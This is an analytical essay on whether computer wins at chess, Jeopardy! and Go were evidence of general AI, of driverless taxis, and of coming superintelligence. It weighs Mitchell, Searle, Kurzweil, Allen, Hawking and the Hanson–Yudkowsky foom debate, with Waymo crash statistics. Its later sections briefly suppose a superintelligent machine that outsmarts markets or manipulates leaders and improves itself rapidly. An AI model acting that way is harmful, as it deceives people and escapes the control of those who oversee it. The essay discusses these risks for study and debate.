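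In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. The first is the belief that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum. Another is what Drew McDermott in 1976 called the "wishful mnemonic". If a programmer names part of a program UNDERSTAND, he may persuade himself and others that it understands something. McDermott suggested that the programmer call it G0034 instead and see whether he could still convince anybody.

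The words used to describe a program can suggest abilities it doesn't have. An IBM executive said that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds. A person who had read them would be an extraordinary doctor, but fewer people would have expected Watson to be one if he had said that it could process the texts and retrieve passages from them. Mitchell finds the same problem in benchmarks named after broad skills such as reading comprehension, because a program may answer the questions well by exploiting statistical patterns, without having the skill.

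The remaining fallacies Mitchell describes are that whatever is easy for people will be easy for machines, and that intelligence is all in the brain. Against the second, she cites evidence that human thought depends heavily on the body and emotions, so a machine without them may lack something important. This is the most speculative part of her case, because evidence about how humans think doesn't show that a machine must work the same way to reach the same abilities. The sceptics' third premise is that machines can reach a human skill by a very different route.

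One of her examples of the first-step fallacy is also questionable. She lists Deep Blue, Watson and GPT-3 as systems that people had described as steps toward something more general, but five years later GPT-3 looks different from the other two. It could already do a range of language tasks without separate training for each, and most of the systems now discussed as candidates for AGI are its successors or close relatives. Whether language models can reach general intelligence is still disputed. But "a step toward general intelligence" described GPT-3 much better than it described Deep Blue, and this is true even if not every improvement in AI lies on one continuum. GPT-3's developers extended the same approach to more and more tasks, which nobody could do with Deep Blue's knowledge of chess.

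### Hard for whom?

A win at chess also impresses people because chess is hard for us, but tasks that are hard for us are often easier for computers than things a small child can do. The roboticist Hans Moravec noticed this in 1988. It was comparatively easy to make computers play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as adults, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. People call this Moravec's paradox.

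Moravec used evolution to explain why seeing and moving are harder to program than deliberate reasoning, a pattern Marvin Minsky summed up as "easy things are hard". Moravec wrote that the parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving contain a billion years of experience of how to survive in the world. Deliberate reasoning is much newer and depends on this older, mostly unconscious knowledge. We notice the effort of working out a chess move but not the effort of recognising the board, so we underestimate how complicated recognition is.

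DeepMind's researchers called Go one of the "most challenging of domains". Mitchell asks who finds it challenging, and cites psychologist Gary Marcus's example of charades. Most people can play charades without training, but it requires acting, language and a good idea of what other people are thinking. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that these abilities were far beyond anything AI could do.

The paradox is a good reason not to rank tasks for machines by how hard people find them, but it is less useful for predicting which tasks will be hard for machines. Mitchell's list of the hardest things for machines included carrying on a conversation, which language models now do fluently. The famous examples are also the surprising ones. Adding two small numbers is easy for both people and computers, and predicting next year's share prices is hard for both, so neither is cited as an example of the paradox.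 To find out whether things that are easy for people tend to be hard for machines, researchers would have to compare the two on a much less selective list of tasks.

This weakens the paradox as a general law, but the paradox still counts against the inference from chess. Anyone who draws that inference has to assume that a machine that has mastered a hard task will easily do easier ones, and a few clear exceptions are enough to show that this can't be taken for granted.

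### Searle's different objection

John Searle complained in an article in *The Wall Street Journal* that Watson did not know it had won. The blog post *Just FYI* quotes the article at length. People sometimes cite his complaint together with the arguments above, but it is about whether Watson understands anything, not how many things it can do.

Searle repeated a thought experiment he first published in 1980. He imagines himself in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the instructions to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either. On this view, Watson manipulated symbols without knowing what they meant.

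The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the instructions and the boxes, and perhaps the whole system understands Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports Searle's answer that he could memorise the instructions and do everything in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for hamburger means.

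Memorising the program might create a second mind in Searle's head. If somebody asks in Chinese what he had for breakfast or what he thinks of Mao, the answers won't be Searle's, because they will depend on beliefs and memories supplied by the program. So if anything understands the conversation, it probably isn't Searle, and his failure to understand doesn't show that nothing does. This reply seems right, but it shows only that Searle hasn't ruled out a second mind, not that there is one.

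We don't need to decide who is right to answer the question of general intelligence, which is defined here by what a system can do or learn. Searle assumes that the room's answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. If his argument works, it works equally well against a computer that could hold any conversation and learn any job, so it can't help us tell such a computer from one that can only play *Jeopardy!*.

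In *Watson Still Can't Think*, the philosophers Sean Kelly and Dreyfus (2011) concede that Dreyfus's old arguments against rule-based programs don't apply to Watson's statistical methods, but they object that Watson can't tell what is relevant. A *Jeopardy!* clue under "U.S. Cities" might ask what Rochester, New York, grew up beside, and the answer is the Erie Canal. A person sees at once that it doesn't matter here that a canal isn't a city, but that it does matter that Toronto isn't in the U.S. when the clue asks for a city. Watson had learned only that answers fairly often don't fit their category.

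This is a claim about ability, so researchers can test it by giving a machine new clues of both kinds. Kelly and Dreyfus then say that things are relevant to people because they matter to us, whereas nothing matters to a computer. That may well be true of Watson, but a machine that sorted every clue correctly without caring about any of them would still have the ability they said was missing.

### How much should a win change our minds?

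The third premise shows that a win doesn't prove general ability, but a win may still be evidence of it. To judge how strong that evidence is, we need to compare two hypotheses. One is that general methods, which work on many different tasks, are advancing. The other is that only specialised engineering is advancing. The first hypothesis is more modest than the claim that machines are close to general intelligence.

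Suppose the odds that general methods are advancing are 1 to 4 before the match, a probability of 20%. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the ratio of the two chances in each row:

| | Chance of a win if general methods are advancing | Chance of a win if only specialised engineering is | Ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists could probably have won anyway | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
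| Specialists would probably have failed | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 69% |

In the first row, the odds become 1.5 to 4, or about 27% (1.5 / 5.5). In the second, they become 9 to 4, or about 69% (9 / 13). Both rows assume a 0.9 chance of a win if general methods were advancing. The results differ because the rows assume different chances of a win if general methods were not advancing. An enthusiast who asks only whether we would expect a win from general progress ignores that second number.

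That number depends on how the machine won. Take the first row and divide the wins into two kinds, those that relied on methods built for the game and those that relied on a method that works on many tasks. Again the figures are invented, but they add up to the same 0.9 and 0.6:

| What we know about the win | Chance if general methods are advancing | Chance if only specialised engineering is | Probability afterwards |
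|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the machine won | 0.90 | 0.60 | 27% |
| It used methods built for the game | 0.30 | 0.55 | 12% |
| It used a method that works on many tasks | 0.60 | 0.05 | 75% |

In the middle row, the probability falls from 20% to 12% even though the machine has beaten the champion. This is because the team would have been more likely to use a general method if good ones had been available. A hand-built victory such as Deep Blue's can therefore be mild evidence against general progress, even if it is excellent engineering.

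Relying on a lot of data for a single task should also make a win weaker evidence of general progress, but how much weaker depends on whether the same way of generating data works for other tasks. AlphaGo needed an enormous amount of data, and if DeepMind had needed a different way of generating it for every game, AlphaGo would have looked like another expensive specialised project. But AlphaZero used the same procedure to learn Go, chess and shogi without any human games, which is hard to explain if only specialised engineering was advancing.

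Even then, the tasks have to be different enough. Three board games in which both players see everything are much more alike than a board game and a conversation, so success at all three should raise the ratio less than success at three very different tasks would. AlphaZero also carried over only its method from game to game, whereas Watson's improvement on TREC questions was evidence of the stronger kind of transfer, though to a very similar task.

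We also can't simply add up the famous wins, because they may share an explanation that has nothing to do with general methods. For instance, rich companies may choose contests they think they can win. If the wins by Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo were independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise a probability of 20% to about 46%. But anyone who accepts the shared explanation for the first win should be less surprised by the second and third, and change her mind less.

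### Where the sceptics go too far

Brooks says that making chess programs play better than any human brings us "no closer to competence in chess". Chollet says that solving a task with unlimited knowledge or data brings us no closer to general AI. Both claims are much stronger than the third premise. A win is no evidence at all only if it is exactly as likely whether or not general methods are advancing, and neither Brooks nor Chollet shows that. They do give good reasons to think that the two likelihoods are often close, and that a win is sometimes less likely when general methods are advancing.

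Chollet supported his view by noting that, as far as he knew in 2019, AlphaGo and AlphaZero had no applications outside board games. AlphaTensor and AlphaProof are two later applications. His main point still holds, because both worked on problems that resemble games, but the lack of applications in 2019 was poor evidence that there would never be any.

Brooks also says that language models "cannot reason at all". He doesn't say what would count as reasoning, and a version of Gemini has since reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. He could reply that the way the model gets its answers isn't reasoning. That objection would be more like Searle's, and we could infer little from it about which problems such a model can solve.

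Chollet accepted that systems based on deep learning might generalise much better than those of 2019, but said that nobody could show this just by beating people at another video game. Researchers would have to measure how well a system handled tasks its developers had not prepared it for, and how much knowledge and practice it needed to learn them.

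## Did the game wins foretell driverless cars?

Waymo, which grew out of Google's driverless-car project, opened its driverless taxis to the general public in October 2020, according to Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním*. Deep Blue had won 23 years earlier, Watson nearly ten and AlphaGo four and a half. We can't use these gaps to work out how long after a game win driverless cars should arrive, because all three are measured to the same event. Some famous win would have preceded driverless taxis whenever they arrived. The more useful questions are whether the people who linked the two had good reasons, and whether anything used to win the games could help a car drive.

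### Who linked the games to driving?

In a 2012 column in *Communications of the ACM*, Moshe Vardi comes close to treating computers' wins at games as evidence that driverless vehicles are coming. He calls Watson's win AI's next major milestone after Deep Blue's, and says that recent worries about AI show how far it has come. One worry came from the technologist Jaron Lanier, who had predicted that it would become inconceivable to put a person behind the wheel of a truck or cab. Vardi ends with Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and suggests that Simon may have been wrong only about the timing. Because Vardi includes the game wins and the trucks in one story of steady progress, a reader could easily conclude that a machine that is good at *Jeopardy!* will soon be able to drive, though he never says so.

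Lanier (2011), in *The Local-Global Flip, or, "The Lanier Effect"*, based his own argument on driverless cars that Google and researchers in Europe and Asia had already demonstrated. He expected the change "not next year, but this century at the very least", and probably early in the century. He also thought software would stay buggy enough to need human oversight. Vardi shortened the timing to "the not-too-far future".

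Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT attribute both Google's driverless car and Watson to the exponential growth of computing power. In a long passage from their 2011 book, *Race Against the Machine*, reprinted in WBUR's *Can We Win The 'Race Against The Machine'?* (2012), they describe the car as a sign of how well computers now recognise patterns, and Watson as a sign of what computers can do by combining pattern recognition with language. They illustrate the growth with the old story of the inventor of chess, who asks his emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third and so on. After 32 squares he has about 4 billion grains, roughly the yield of a large field, and on the second half of the board the numbers become absurd. If computing power has doubled every 18 months since 1958, the 32nd doubling came in 2006 (32 × 1.5 = 48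 years). Brynjolfsson and McAfee present the car and Watson as early products of the second half of the board.

That date means very little, because nothing special happens at the 32nd doubling and a different starting year would have given a different date. But the idea of a shared cause is a good one, since it could make a quiz win a sign that driverless cars were coming, even if nothing from the quiz program is used in the cars.

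Suppose someone in 2011 thinks there is a 30% chance that computers have become powerful enough for messy real-world tasks. She gives driverless taxis a 60% chance of arriving within ten years if computers are that powerful and a 10% chance if they aren't, which makes 25% overall. She also thinks Watson had an 80% chance of winning if computers are that powerful and a 40% chance if they aren't, and that the two achievements have no other connection. Watson's win then raises her estimate that computers are powerful enough from 30% to 46%, and her estimate for driverless taxis from 25% to 33%.

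However, Google had announced in October 2010, three months before Watson's match, that its cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with only minor help from the person at the wheel. If that news had already made her 95% sure about computers, Watson's win would raise the chance of driverless taxis only from 57.5% to 58.7%. I made up these percentages, but they show why someone who knew about the cars would learn little about driving from Watson's win.

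Vardi made a more direct argument in Communications of the ACM in 2016, after AlphaGo had won its third game against Lee Sedol. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and that studying the theory of the motorcar doesn't teach anyone to drive. Some economists saw this as a major barrier to automation. AlphaGo had acquired something like intuition through practice, so Vardi thought machine learning could get around this barrier. He expected engineers to solve the technical problems of driving within a decade.

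AlphaGo showed that a machine can learn a skill that nobody can fully spell out. This removes one reason for thinking that driving is impossible to automate, but it doesn't help predict how long the remaining problems will take to solve. Vardi's forecast needed other support, and he cited some: a driverless car's success in a desert race and the efforts of car companies.

Others mentioned game wins and driverless cars together without treating one as evidence for the other. James Manyika of McKinsey, speaking at the Council on Foreign Relations, named both among the demonstrations that had made AI real to most people. A 2014 article by Stephen Hawking and others lists both as landmarks.

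Some critics thought that self-driving cars were as narrow as Watson. In *Yes, "We've Been Wrong About Robots Before," and We Still Are*, Larson (2014) attacked a Bloomberg article that used self-driving cars and *Jeopardy!*-winning supercomputers to support new predictions of human-level machines. He called Watson worthless outside the quiz. He wrote that the car used satellite positioning, cameras and a laser to locate itself on a detailed map, which he likened to the grid of a game. He told readers not to expect such cars on the market soon, since the laser alone cost $80,000.

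Larson was too hard on Watson, which did well on TREC questions after some adaptation. His point about the car's narrowness is reasonable, but a taxi doesn't need to hold a conversation or play chess, so this was no reason to expect the car to fail. Of his objections, only the price of the laser had much bearing on when people could ride in a driverless car.

### What could Watson or AlphaGo do for a car?

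Early AI researchers chose games partly because games leave out much of what makes driving hard. In *Bothersome Bystanders and Self Driving Cars* and other posts from 2018, Brooks writes that Alan Turing thought the sensors and motors of the 1940s might not be good enough for a machine that moved around, so he suggested starting with games and code-breaking. In the 1960s, researchers could type in a chess player's moves, but to give a computer a picture they had to photograph the scene, print it, and scan the print one point at a time.

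Watson received its clues as text, and AlphaGo was given the exact position of every stone. A car has to work out what is around it from cameras, radar and lasers, which is the sort of task Moravec's paradox is about. AlphaGo's type of neural network is useful for this, but researchers developed it for image recognition before applying it to Go.

A driver also has to predict what other people will do. A network like AlphaGo's policy network could learn from recordings of human drivers what people tend to do at a junction. Tree search could also help by comparing what might happen if the car slows down with what might happen if it changes lane. But a Go program has one opponent, who waits for a turn, and the rules determine the exact position after each move. On a road, several people move at once, and no rule lists everything they might do. The car also can't assume, as Deep Blue did, that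 everyone else will do whatever is worst for it, because then it would never pull out into traffic.

Self-play would be even harder to apply to driving. A Go program can play millions of games and learn from every loss, but a car can't learn by crashing. Engineers can let it practise in a simulator, but they have to make the simulated pedestrians and drivers behave like real ones, or the car may learn habits that are dangerous on a real street.

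Watson's most useful idea for a car is probably the way it combined many unreliable scores into one estimate of confidence. A car with several kinds of sensor has a similar problem when they disagree. Watson's programs for comparing sentences would be no use for driving, and the whole system was far too slow. It took three to five seconds to answer a clue, and a car at 30 miles an hour travels 40 to 67 metres in that time. Watson could also stay silent when it was unsure, whereas a car that stops when it is unsure may cause a crash if it stops in the wrong place.

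The largest difference between these games and driving is how often the machine may fail. Watson got about 15% of its answers wrong in its 2010 tests, and AlphaGo lost one of its five games against Lee, yet both were good enough to win their matches. Human drivers in one large American study had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Even if a driver made only one decision per mile that could cause a crash, a machine would have to get no more than about four in a million wrong to do as well as people.

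These failures often involve rare situations. Brooks discusses a report in The Verge about whether driverless cars could cope with someone on a pogo stick. It quoted the AI researcher Andrew Ng as saying that many teams could handle one at a pedestrian crossing, but that bouncing down a motorway would be really dangerous, and that governments should ask people to be "lawful and considerate". Brooks hoped that Ng had been misquoted. He objected that driverless cars were supposed to fit into existing streets, but now everybody else would have to change their behaviour for the cars. Pedestrians often break the rules, a problem that doesn't arise in Go because players can only make legal moves.

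### From the desert to paid rides

In 2004, seven years after Deep Blue's victory, DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Winning the Race With Ever-Smarter Machines* gives the length of the route as 142 miles. The most successful vehicle covered less than eight miles. Anyone who had taken the chess match as a sign that cars would soon drive themselves would have been disappointed by the result.

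In a 2004 book, the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a truck driver's left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of a task that computers couldn't easily take over. They wrote that the turn involved so many factors that it was hard to imagine finding the rules. In the passage that Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote, Levy and Murnane wrote only that such tasks were "at present enormously difficult" to put into software, which was true in 2004. Brynjolfsson and McAfee nonetheless summarise this as a claim that driving was "not automatable", and people often cite it as a failed prediction. Levy and Murnane's mistake was to overestimate how big an obstacle the lack of written rules would be.

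A Stanford vehicle drove more than 100 miles across the desert to win DARPA's 2005 race, and in 2007 DARPA moved the contest to streets with traffic. Google announced its driverless cars in 2010. Brynjolfsson and McAfee thought the challenge of driving on populated roads had "largely been met", and The Economist's *How quickly can people learn new skills?* (2014), a review of their next book, said that "machines have mastered driving". But another Economist article, quoted in the blog post *Race Against the Machine*, called the speed at which such cars would reach the market "hard to guess".

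The evidence that Google's cars had mastered driving was weaker than it sounded. At 4.06 crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 0.6 crashes in 140,000 miles, so a car could cover that distance without causing a crash and still be more dangerous than a human driver. Google's cars also had someone behind the wheel to help. They were good evidence that automated driving was possible, but they hadn't travelled nearly far enough to show that it was safe.

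In March 2018, an experimental Uber car that was driving itself killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in the Phoenix area. That year, Brooks wrote that he was pessimistic about when truly self-driving cars would arrive.

The delays gave people some reason to doubt that the cars would come at all. Reviewing Brynjolfsson and McAfee's book in Law & Liberty, a reviewer noted that the futurist Ray Kurzweil had promised much the same things years before, and warned that some of them might take several decades, "if ever". Suppose somebody had given driverless taxis a 50% chance of arriving by a certain year, a 30% chance of arriving later and a 20% chance of never arriving. If that year passes without them, the chance that they never arrive doubles to 40%, but a later arrival is still more likely, at 60%. Progress during the wait also matters. The distance covered by the best vehicle had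 risen from less than eight miles to over a hundred in a year, which would be surprising if the problem were hopeless.

### How well do the cars drive in 2026?

By February 2023, Waymo (2023) had reported its first million miles with no human driver. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and would have reached a million by early 2026 if growth had continued at that rate. Growth was slower, and Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports more than 500,000 paid rides a week in September 2026. Forecasts based on actual driving can be too optimistic as well. Still, half a million rides a week is a real business. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counts 14 cities at the start of that month, and Las Vegas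 soon became the fifteenth.

Waymo has compared its record with that of human drivers in five metropolitan areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, has published a separate study of older and more limited data. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* describe its results.

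| | Waymo's own analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, up to June 2026 | 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Crashes with injuries | 82% fewer than human drivers | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with serious injuries or deaths | 95% fewer | – |
| All crashes that a person would probably report | – | 68% fewer |

Waymo has an interest in these figures, and it had to estimate some of them. People don't report every minor crash, so Waymo applied a 32% correction to the human injury figures. Even without the correction, its cars would have had roughly three-quarters fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The IIHS also found lower crash rates for Waymo's cars, except in Austin, where their rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

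A harder objection to answer is that Waymo's cars are new and full of expensive sensors, while the human figures include old cars and distracted drivers. Some critics said in Infobae that the comparison mostly shows how well automatic emergency braking works. A fairer comparison would use attentive drivers in new cars with the same automatic braking. Waymo might still do better, but by a smaller margin. The comparison also excludes motorways, can't fully adjust for the time of day, and covers places where it hardly ever snows.

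Deaths are too rare for a separate comparison. Brooks puts road deaths in the United States at 35,000 a year, and people there drive about 3 trillion miles a year. At that rate, 271 million miles would result in only about three deaths, and chance could easily double that number or cut it to one.

Driverless cars still need people to oversee them, as Lanier expected. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports data from the state's regulator showing that Waymo's remote staff helped its cars in California 161,824 times from July to September, or about once every 206 miles. The rate per mile had not improved since the previous quarter. This doesn't mean that there would have been a crash every 206 miles without help, since a car that can't handle a situation can stop and wait.

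Waymo also stopped using freeways for more than two months from May 2026. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, it wanted to improve how its cars handled construction sites. No Waymo car had been in a reported crash connected with freeway construction in Phoenix, so the pause may have been a sensible precaution, but human drivers can adapt to new construction sites without one.

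Tesla is some way behind Waymo. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports that its robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without supervision by the end of September 2026, a distance Waymo's cars cover in California in less than a week. Tesla's cars mostly kept to slower routes in parts of six metropolitan areas. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that in November Tesla began offering public rides there in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. The company says customers' own cars may be able to drive unsupervised from the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its robotaxi zones.

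Vardi's 2016 forecast that engineers would solve the technical problems within a decade was therefore about half right. Paying passengers can ride without a driver in many American cities, more than most sceptics expected at the time. But Waymo's cars drive 50 million miles a quarter, only about one in every 15,000 miles that Americans drive, and they still need help and limits on where they go.

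### Did general intelligence solve driving?

The cars succeeded through an enormous effort aimed at driving, not through adapting a machine that had won at Go or *Jeopardy!* Google's engineers used the data they had collected for Google Maps and Street View, and fitted the cars with video, radar and lasers. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has mapped in advance.

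Yann LeCun's comparison with a 17-year-old learner shows the difference, though it is a little unfair to the machines because the teenager has already spent 17 years learning to see, judge distances and guess what other people are about to do. But she didn't learn those skills in order to drive, and she can also use them on a bicycle or in a crowded kitchen. A Waymo car can transfer what it has learned to another city, which is valuable, but its task there is still driving.

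So Vardi was right that driverless cars were coming, and Larson could also be right that they were narrow. Because a specialised effort was enough to put robotaxis on city streets, their arrival is weak evidence of general intelligence. The game wins were also weak evidence that robotaxis would arrive. A "level 5" car, which LeCun says nobody has built, would be better evidence of general intelligence because it would have to drive on unmapped roads and in unfamiliar weather without calling a person for help.

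## Do the game wins support forecasts of superintelligence?

Forecasts of superintelligence are harder to check than forecasts of driverless taxis, which already exist, because nobody has yet shown a machine that experts agree is superintelligent. But the people who argued about superintelligence after the game wins also made smaller claims, such as what kind of software a general machine would need and how suddenly a machine could improve. We can partly check those claims against later events.

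Much of the argument concerns the "singularity". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge defined it in 1993 as the point at which machines become more intelligent than people and start improving themselves, too fast for anyone to predict or control (University of Sydney, *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity*, 2026). Vinge expected superhuman machines between 2005 and 2030 (Markoff, 2016). Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, put the singularity at about 2045.

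### Kurzweil's reading of Watson

When Watson won, the writer Stephen Gordon asked whether the singularity had just happened on *Jeopardy!*. The New Atlantis replied that if it had, "the Singularity is damned underwhelming".

Kurzweil claimed much less than that, but he did think Watson was an important milestone. He argued that human thought is hierarchical. People combine symbols into an idea, give that idea its own symbol, and use the new symbol in a larger idea. The word "mortgage" covers a loan, a house and a promise to repay, and we can use it in a sentence about interest rates without spelling that out. Language is hierarchical in the same way, and computers had always handled it poorly. Goertzel's *Watson* (2011) quotes Kurzweil calling the system "a stunning example" of computers starting to do what had seemed unique to humans.

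Language also mattered to Kurzweil because people have written down so much of what they know. He argued in *How to Make a Mind* (2013) that a machine that could really read would eventually be able to learn everything on the web. He admitted that Watson's command of language was somewhat below an educated person's and that its perfect memory had made up the difference. Watson might find the themes of *A Tale of Two Cities* if somebody had already written about them, he said, but it could not work them out just by reading the novel.

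Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought Watson was much closer to a supercharged search engine than to a "robot overlord". He thought a design like Watson's "barely scratches the surface" of human intelligence, which also includes abstract thinking without words, learning habits, visual imagination and having new ideas. But he was confident that Watson's successors would play without stupid mistakes within ten years, and he expected its technologies to contribute to the eventual creation of superhuman machines.

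So Goertzel and Kurzweil mostly disagreed about how much of intelligence comes with language. If mastering language gives a machine most of what people know and many of their ways of reasoning, then progress in language is progress toward general intelligence, but it is a smaller step if language is one ability among many. Watson's win couldn't settle this, since most clues only required it to find a short fact.

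### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves replied to Kurzweil in an article, "The Singularity Isn't Near". Allen had some experience of the problem because his company Vulcan had started its own AI project, HALO, which Scientific American mentioned when discussing research similar to Watson.

Allen and Greaves mainly argued that faster computers are not enough. Running today's software a thousand times faster would only produce the same answers sooner. Somebody also has to write more intelligent software, and they thought this would require a deep scientific understanding of human cognition. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists three ways to get that software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045. Copying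 a brain would take more than a perfect scan, because researchers would also need to know how the scanned parts behave. They thought AI research was far from creating an equivalent from scratch and was not speeding up exponentially.

They expected progress to be slow because of what they called the "complexity brake", meaning that in many areas of science, the more researchers learn, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation between neurons. Important discoveries also come at irregular intervals, according to the extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, so a smooth curve is a poor guide to when the next one will come.

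They used Watson as an example of how far AI had to go. The science writer Matt Ridley reports that Allen called its knowledge brittle and domain-specific, meaning that it fails outside the subjects it was prepared for. Such systems could not, in their example, infer that a tightrope walker must have excellent balance. One reader, whose comment appears in *Why the singularity is hard and won’t be happening on schedule*, accepted that AI was brittle but suspected that once a machine could make that inference, human-level AI would not be far off.

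Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen appeared not to have read the book whose title he was parodying. The longer extracts in *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) give his arguments.

Allen and Greaves had said that trends like Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" are not physical laws and "will work until they don't". Kurzweil answered that we can predict the behaviour of a gas very precisely without knowing where any one molecule will go. In the same way, he thought, the price and power of computing follow a smooth curve even though individual research projects are unpredictable. When one technology reaches its limit, as vacuum tubes did in the 1950s, researchers have a strong incentive to find the next.

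The gas comparison is weaker than it looks. When N independent things each vary at random, the relative variation of their average shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, so the variation is around one part in 160 billion. For 100 independent research projects it would be one part in ten, and real projects aren't independent, because they compete for the same money and copy each other's ideas. Kurzweil did have evidence of long, steady growth in computing per dollar, but that doesn't answer Allen and Greaves, who had asked where the software would come from.

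Kurzweil had a better answer to the claim that the brain is too complicated. In a 2005 chapter reproduced in Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, he estimated that the human genome contains only 30 to 100 million bytes of design information after allowing for repetition. The brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections, so even at one byte per connection, that is at least a million times too little to specify each one separately. The brain's design must therefore consist largely of repeated patterns, and experience must supply the rest. Kurzweil thought experience could do the same for a machine.

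This shows that a full description of the design can be short, but not that the design will be easy to find. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet programmers took decades to write a program that played it well.

AI Impacts concluded that Allen's article gave too little support for its claim that progress would be too slow, and that people with at least as much expertise disagreed. Settling the matter would take comparable measurements of progress in brain science and AI, which a quiz match wouldn't provide. Kurzweil's curves and Allen's doubts about software would have been just as strong if Jennings had won.

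### The 2014 warning

In 2014 *The Independent* published *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a warning about AI by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a well-known AI textbook. They listed self-driving cars, the *Jeopardy!* win and digital assistants such as Siri as recent landmarks, and said these would probably pale beside what the coming decades would bring. They wrote that creating AI might be the biggest event in human history, and might also be the last unless people learned to avoid the risks.

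Andrew Leonard replied in Salon's *Stephen Hawking freaks out about artificial intelligence* (2014) that the landmarks were bad examples. He attributed Google's cars to cheap sensors and fast data processing, and said much the same of Siri. He argued that engineers had become better at using "brute force" and pattern matching on large amounts of data, but that machines were hardly closer to real intelligence than 20 years earlier. He quoted the *Jeopardy!* example without discussing it, though much of his argument would apply to Watson.

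Leonard was right that a list of products is poor evidence that superintelligence is approaching. His explanation of why the products should not worry anyone is less convincing now. He attributed them to fast processors and pattern matching on huge amounts of data, which also fairly describes how developers later built language models. He also objected that the cars were not self-aware. The scientists had worried about machines that could outsmart financial markets or manipulate leaders, and a machine might do either without being self-aware.

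Most of their warning doesn't depend on the landmarks. They said that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain does. This is a reason to think superintelligence is possible, whether or not computers win at *Jeopardy!*, but it doesn't show when to expect it.

They also used an argument that the mathematician Irving Good made in 1965. If people can design a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine should be able to design a better one, and so on. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers defines the resulting "intelligence explosion" as a rapid rise to superintelligence in which each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one.

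Good's argument leaves out how long each generation takes. Suppose the first takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. The total time for any number of generations is then less than

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 years

Now suppose the complexity brake is stronger, and each generation takes 20% longer than the last because the remaining problems are harder. Ten generations then take about 26 years. The machines improve themselves in both cases, but only the first case is an explosion. To predict which case we will get, we need to know whether better machines speed up research faster than research gets harder, and a match against a quiz champion doesn't measure that.

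The article's last argument was about preparation. If aliens sent a message saying that they would arrive in a few decades, we would not simply tell them to call when they got here. That is sensible, but we have no such arrival date for superintelligence. The article's main evidence for worrying about the coming decades in particular is landmarks such as Watson's win. A reader who thinks Watson is no evidence at all might still want research on the risks, because even a modest chance of such a large danger is worth some preparation, but she would have less reason to hurry.

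### AlphaGo Zero and the argument about "foom"

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had been arguing for years about how suddenly machines might overtake people. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the original exchange. "Foom" is slang for a very fast rise in one system's abilities. Hanson accepted that AI could make the whole economy grow faster, but he doubted that a single small system could outgrow the rest of the world across the full range of work that people do.

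In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counts AlphaGo Zero, which appeared that October and had learned Go without human games, as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. As he understood Hanson, rapid progress across many fields was unlikely because an AI would need a great deal of accumulated human knowledge and many specialised parts from different companies. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. It was also simpler than earlier versions and came from one laboratory. In about two years, Go programs had gone from losing to professionals to playing far better than them. They had done so without redesigning themselves, so Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps might not even require self-improvement.

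He said that AlphaGo was not a general AI, but argued that if abilities normally grow slowly and one field at a time, even a narrow system should not have improved as AlphaGo did.

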